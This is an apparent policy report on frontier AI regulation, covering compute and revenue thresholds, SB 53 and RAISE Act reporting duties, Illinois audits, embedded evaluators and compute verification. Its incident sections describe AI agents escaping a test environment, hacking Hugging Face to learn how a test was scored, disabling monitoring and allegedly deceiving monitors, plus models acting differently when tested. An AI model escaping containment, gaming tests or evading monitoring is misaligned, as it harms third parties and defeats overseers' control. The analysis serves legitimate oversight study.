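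All tests of a firm's size miss small, efficient developers by design, since one purpose of these tests is to spare small companies. This gap is more serious the sooner such developers can match a dangerous capability. If large firms always reach it first, an authority may have a year or two to learn from their models and prepare, but it will get no warning from a size test if a small firm is first.

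Different duties could have different triggers. A test of research spending could decide which companies must have safety procedures and report on their internal work. Anyone else who reaches a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP could have to file a short notice, and a model below that threshold could be covered if there were evidence of a dangerous capability. SB 53 instead applies most of its duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If meeting either one were enough, the law would cover the rich firm in the table, but it would also need a definition that excluded large companies that do no frontier AI work.

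California will soon revisit these choices. The Department of Technology must give the legislature recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists, among the statute's criteria, whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first criterion. Revenue is simpler, and outsiders can verify it for companies that publish audited accounts. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger but do poorly on all three criteria.

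A separate state report of November 2026 would make the threshold less important. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement does not explain how the state would adapt these standards to a company with ten employees.

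## Reporting duties

Reporting is the lightest duty a law can impose on the developers it covers. A report does not make a model safer, but it lets an authority ask questions, send inspectors or warn other companies. How much the authority can do depends on what the report describes.

### Four kinds of report

A report of compute holdings lists each cluster's owner, location and capacity. An authority can use the capacity to work out the largest training run the owner could complete in a given time. It can also compare the declared chips with sales records and electricity use, and it knows whom to call in an emergency.

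A report of a training run describes what a developer is doing, or plans to do, with those chips. If it arrives before the run starts, officials have time to check the site's security and prepare tests of the finished model. They can also compare it with a report of the compute the developer holds. Suppose a developer's clusters can perform 10^27 FLOP a year and its declared runs add up to 2 × 10^26. Customers' queries may account for the other 8 × 10^26, but officials would need both reports to know there was a difference to ask about.

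A report on a model's risks describes the developer's tests, their results, and the precautions the developer takes. Officials can use these reports to compare companies, notice dangers that nobody tests for, and penalise developers that don't take the precautions they describe.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. It lets an authority warn other companies that have the same weakness and start an investigation while the computer logs still exist.

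### The federal reports that ended in 2025

Executive Order 14110 required every kind of report in this list except incident reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Developers that planned or ran training above the order's threshold had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

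In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was already using the act to obtain reports from developers. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The government has not published what developers reported before then, so there is little public evidence of how well officials could have used the information.

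No federal duty appears to have replaced it. CSIS notes that the federal government has since actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. *United States*, Tam's November 2026 overview of frontier AI rules, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed mandatory audits and incident reports, but none of these bills has become law. The closest equivalent to a report of compute held is the monthly report that American companies file under the November 2026 export rule, which covers only chips in five foreign countries. So no US authority seems to receive regular reports of training runs or clusters inside the United States. The European Commission does receive notice of large training runs under the two-week rule described earlier.

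Without reports of training runs, California can't be sure which developers its AI law, SB 53, covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identifies only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classifies only OpenAI as a large one.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, concerns risks and incidents. AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute.

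A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The developer must follow its framework, but the law sets no safety standard of its own, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

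Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give a basic product description, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute defines a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a model kept inside the company needs no transparency report.

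Confidential summaries partly fill that gap. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members.

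A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office only has to review those from developers. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

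The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut it from $10 million in the last round of amendments. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. The penalty section applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

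The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. The state can therefore learn of problems even if the company is unwilling to report them. Amendments removed the same protection for contractors.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its biggest difference from California's is that large frontier developers must register with the state. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and the deadline is 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new state office will then have a list of the companies it supervises. California's law does not provide for such a list.

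| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Required |
| Safety framework | Published | Published |
| Report on each new model | Published | Published |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

New York has also set up a research centre at the State University of New York at Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will help the office review companies' frameworks. A spokesperson would not say how the state would act against a company that failed to register. The shorter deadline helps only with events that count as incidents, as California learned in the law's first year.

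### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, though SB 53 did not require it to, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

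The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, such as a cyberattack without human oversight that causes over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack of this type, but no reported damage near that size |
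| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Depends on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring |

Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That falls far short of the law's two measures of catastrophe, a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The narrow wording was deliberate, as the final amendments listed in the legislative analysis include limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

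Unlike other incidents, deception has to be reported even if nobody is hurt. The statute exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit, but this would probably not have excused OpenAI, because the July test measured hacking skills. However, escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception. California's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents in internal use could disable monitoring. Disabling monitoring fits the deception category better than the intrusion does, but the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies.

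The compute threshold did not exclude OpenAI as a company, since it was already a large frontier developer in January. But the duty to report covers only incidents involving a frontier model, so it would apply only if at least one of the models in the intrusion took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI said several models took part, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards, but it has not published that model's training compute. If all the models were below the threshold, SB 53 would only have "encouraged" a report. Even if all of them were above it, the harm definition would have excluded the event unless the agents' conduct counted as deception. The harm definition therefore explains the gap whether or not the compute threshold was also an obstacle.

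The compute threshold could matter more for other developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, an escape by one of those models would not be reportable even if it killed someone.

### What the state learned without a report

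On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the intrusion under public nuisance and unfair competition law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks. If the numbers are right, the public learned of at most a third of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, and the state learned of the rest only by investigating.

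That investigation was slow and contested. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for limiting its rules to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The July intrusion is a problem for this argument, because a state that hears only of deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn of a demonstrated risk too late. Reports of near misses, such as an escape that does little damage, can alert an authority to a risk before it causes serious harm.

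### Proposals for a wider duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit this definition. According to the state's complaint, an agent also escaped during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. That episode might not fit, because it need not have exposed anyone's confidential information. The definition also would not cover agents that disable monitoring inside OpenAI.

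Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 was broader. In it, he asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including the recent hacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This suggests that he, too, thought the problem was how incidents are defined.

The resulting state review recommends wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers, and requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That disclosure would restore a little of the federal reporting on compute and cover work that a report on a single training run could miss.

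The review's effect on the compute threshold is less clear. The review's baseline standards would bind every AI company, according to the Governor of California, but only major developers, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the new incident duty still covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, it will close the gap for OpenAI's largest models but perhaps not for most of Anthropic's. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

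### Objections

Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53, arguing that the reports it requires could expose trade secrets. The statute lets a developer redact trade secrets from published documents if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. Redaction protects companies well, but it weakens the reports because a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result.

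The same groups warned that the confidential summaries would attract criminals and foreign spies. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials who need them, but neither measure stops hackers. The state can reduce the damage from a breach by collecting less detail. A summary need not contain model weights or instructions for repeating an attack, and general descriptions of a risk are usually safe to share. Epoch AI already publishes the locations and approximate sizes of the largest sites, which limits what a leaked report of clusters would reveal.

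Developers may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The fear is reasonable, since Bonta's complaint uses an incident count that OpenAI gave investigators. A legislature can still require reports, because American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. But a company that has to decide whether an event was "deceptive" or "material" has a reason to decide that it was not. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots avoid some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA. SB 53 gives developers no comparable protection. A legislature could add it for prompt reports of near misses and still let the state sue over harm that it can prove with other evidence.

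The groups also objected that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days and could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. The law lets developers amend a report, and it ties the fine to the severity of the violation. A 48-hour deadline would strengthen the objection, unless the first report could be a short notice with details to follow.

The hardest objection to answer is that the state may be unable to use the reports it receives. The legislative analysis expected the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps a few million dollars a year. The law covers few developers, so the office's staff should have time to read the reports, but they also have to judge whether a company's tests were any good. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports,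 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and a government that writes detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones. In their view, the law lets the state learn from companies' own practices first. They accept that California needs to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build independent evaluation. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office interpret the reports. But a summary written by the developer contains only what the developer chose to test and report. Somebody else has to examine the model and the company's records to find out what the developer left out.

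## Audits by independent parties

An independent examiner can look for what a developer left out of its own reports. But "audit" can mean several kinds of examination, and a company that has passed one kind may never have undergone the others.

### Compliance, capability and compute

A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the law and its own safety framework require. The auditor reads policies, test records and incident logs, and interviews the staff who apply them. If the framework promises to test each model for bioweapons skills before release, the auditor looks for the results and finds out who approved the release after seeing them. Because the auditor compares the company's conduct with its promises, the audit can miss a danger that the framework leaves out.

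A capability evaluation tests whether a model can, for example, break into a server or help make a pathogen. Evaluators need to run the model many times, preferably without the safeguards that customers get, and to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. They may still miss a skill that their prompts don't bring out, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Tests can also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

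A compute check compares a developer's declared training compute with other evidence. The auditor needs the model's size, the amount of training data, the chip-hours billed and the logs of jobs on each cluster. Even then, the auditor can overlook undisclosed clusters. In the earlier example of a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write synthetic text, an auditor who saw only the training logs would miss that compute.

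No frontier developer appears to have published an independent check of its compute use. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP therefore rests on the company's word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the facts too commercially sensitive to publish. An auditor could still confirm whether each model falls above or below a legal threshold without publishing the totals.

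### One audit cycle in Illinois

Illinois has the first US law requiring yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The terms below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the main audit terms match those in the National Law Review's summary of the signed act.

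The audits apply to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. From 1 January 2027, these developers must give the state's emergency management agency a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the agency publishes a list of those that have filed. The state should therefore know most of the companies it must supervise a year before the audits start.

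The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The bill leaves open whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

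The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read material on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied, and where and why it deviated. The report also covers whether the company's internal controls work, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

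In the engrossed text, the audit covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. On that reading, an auditor would check that the company has a procedure for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported them. The National Law Review, however, describes the audit as covering the whole act.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Under the engrossed text, officials get only a redacted version, even if they ask for more, although another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or later.

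Only the attorney general can sue under the bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whether the company skipped the audit or broke its own framework. An audit that finds a breach gives the attorney general evidence for a case, but the bill has no penalty for an auditor who misses one.

### California regulates the auditors

Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate who may conduct AI audits, but neither they nor SB 53 requires a developer to get one.

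AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 1 January 2029 if they audit the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, the independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. Someone who only tests a model's capabilities would probably not need to register, because such a test does not assess a company's controls.

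SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks. They must report each year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. If a developer hires one and someone sues over harm caused by the developer's model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts have not yet decided how much protection that gives the developer.

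On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two opening dates for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the same order, Newsom asked for advice on placing these organisations inside frontier companies. The November state review described earlier recommended independent testing.

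Illinois will require audits but will not license the auditors. California will license them, although few companies have to hire one. A company subject to both laws could use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, though neither state appears to require this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit mostly reviews decisions the company has already made. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a training run while staff can still change it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outsiders this kind of access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

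Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Because of the "or", a company could meet this wording by hiring an evaluator to test a model, without ever letting an auditor check whether the company follows its own rules.

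Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving access to the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly dispute a redaction. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

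Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people at a frontier laboratory will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a government that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

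OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations on 16 November:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and chooses what to investigate within that run.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people there for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
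- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. This restriction is a serious gap because the Hugging Face intrusion mainly involved an internal model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

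Conversations with staff are restricted too. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion with any employee who is not on an approved list. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

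In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and expects to deepen them over time. The accord requires much less than Altman promised, so OpenAI could comply with it without fulfilling his pledge.

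### What outside reviewers have found

METR completed a separate review of Anthropic before its embedded team could report anything. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic supplied data on staffing, training compute and the test results of unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

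METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

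Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

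A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), comes closer to a compliance audit. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An Illinois auditor will face the same kind of question. If a framework requires extra precautions above a threshold, the auditor and the company may disagree, based on uncertain evidence, about whether a model has crossed it.

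METR has also investigated OpenAI. After the July intrusion, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, documented what the agents had done, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The investigation gave the public far more detail than an incident form could. But it covered only one of the at least 80 losses of control that California later alleged, and Hugging Face had already disclosed that one.

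### Who pays, who appoints and who is liable

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest that financial auditors and credit rating agencies have long had, because the company they examine usually pays them.

| Examination | Who pays | Who appoints | Who answers for a bad opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a US listed company | The company | Its board's audit committee | The auditor, to a regulator and investors |
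| Credit rating of a bond | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | The agency, in limited cases |
| Illinois AI audit | The developer | The developer | No penalty for the auditor |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic grants access | No specific rule |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No specific rule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which approves the staff | No specific rule |

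In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

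Among AI evaluators, Accenture is in the position closest to Andersen's. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they examine. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees may matter little to it, but it also earns money when its customers adopt Anthropic's models. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

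Auditors may also be lenient to keep their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities could choose whichever agency offered the best rating, and many top-rated securities then failed. AI auditors may depend even more on each client. A rating agency has thousands of issuers as customers, but the Illinois law may cover only a handful of developers, so an auditor that loses one could lose much of its income.

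One way for auditors to avoid pressure to please a paying client is to take no money from developers. METR is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR still needs a company's permission to get access, and donations may be too small to pay for yearly audits of every large developer.

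A public body could instead assign the auditors and charge developers for them. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its law among large developers, so it could include auditors' fees in that charge and let the agency choose the auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would have assigned rating agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study. The officials would need to know enough to choose well, and they could come under political pressure. But developers could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

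The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, has focused on what an audit should prove. Its 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assurance levels that range from time-limited reviews to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. These levels would make it harder for a company to buy a shallow review and present it as a thorough one, but they would not change who pays for the audit.

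Liability is harder to fix. An auditor that could be sued for negligence would have more reason to be careful, but one large judgment could bankrupt a nonprofit like METR. Legislators could cap damages or require insurance. They could also limit liability to auditors who ignored evidence they had seen, since even a careful auditor can miss something a company hid.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

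A fair criticism of AI audits is that auditors lack clear criteria for judging models. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules, but no comparable rules define how much help with a virus is too much. OpenAI says there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledges that the terms for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide how auditors gather evidence and document their work, but not how they decide whether a model is safe.

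A compliance audit can start without a common safety standard, because the auditor checks the company against its own framework and the text of the law. Evaluators can also agree on working conditions before they agree on levels of risk. Transluce will describe its access and restrictions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for such conditions, so that readers can compare its review with others. Financial auditing developed in a similar order. In the 1930s, US law began to require audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public, but the accounting profession did not adopt generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s.

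As under SB 53, this approach can reward a company for promising little. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models. The first promised to stop at a lower level of danger and broke its promise, while the second set its limit higher and kept to it. An auditor would fault only the first, even though its framework was more cautious. To avoid this, auditors have to be free to criticise the framework as well as the company's compliance with it. Under the Illinois law, auditors are to recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but they need not assess whether the developer's limits are strict enough.

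## Technical checks on how computing power is used

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's records depends on the developer to keep them honestly. A company that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of its logs, and a government could order its companies to do the same. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check what chips have done from evidence that the owner can't easily fake. Most have agreements between rival states in mind, but a national regulator could use the same methods on domestic companies.

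### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. The inspector has to check that the uses of compute a developer declares are true and follow the rules, and has to rule out large uses that it did not declare. Each part splits in two again. Applied to McCandlish's claim about the training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models, the four questions would be:

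- Did each training run take place as Anthropic's records describe it?
- Does the run, counted by the law's method, come to less than 10^26 FLOP?
- Did other chips in the same data centres contribute to the model without appearing in the records, for example by generating training text?
- Does the company use clusters that the inspector doesn't know about?

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the question the inspector is worst at answering. If the inspector would catch 99% of false records but only 20% of hidden clusters, the developer will hide a cluster and get caught about 20% of the time. Chip registries and satellite images help inspectors find hidden clusters, but most of the newer methods address the other three questions.

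Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. To check smaller jobs, inspectors would have to intrude on many ordinary data centres, and they could not tell small violations from measurement error. An inspector could check a rule about 90% of a model's training data, for example, but not necessarily a rule about every document in it.

### Six layers of evidence

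Baker and colleagues sort the most promising methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could let an inspector answer all four questions without the other layers. Using several layers gives the inspector a backup if one fails.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Clearest view of the work | Owners may be able to defeat the security |
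| Network taps | Separate devices copy data that passes between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Ready to use | Depends on how loyal the people involved are |
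| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready to use | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect their own evidence | Needs no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Chips give the clearest view of how computing power is used because they handle the code and data directly. But they are in the developer's own building, and a rival country may have designed or made them. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after production. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

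Separate devices avoid part of this problem. Engineers can design them for security instead of speed, and inspectors can replace a faulty one without replacing the expensive chip beside it. But inspectors have to infer from outside what the chip is doing, and a developer could hide some work within the margin of error. Millions of chips might also each need their own device.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254, and secrets are hard to keep among hundreds of people. These layers also protect the technical ones, because anyone who tampers with chips on a large scale needs helpers who might talk. A government could reduce the risk of leaks by giving the work to a small, closely watched team. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a secret training run.

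Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve many problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on information from staff and intelligence agencies.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a detailed plan for using the chips themselves as witnesses. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) He assumes a developer that would break a rule only if it could still appear to follow it. The plan works as follows:

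1. A group of governments keeps a chip registry.
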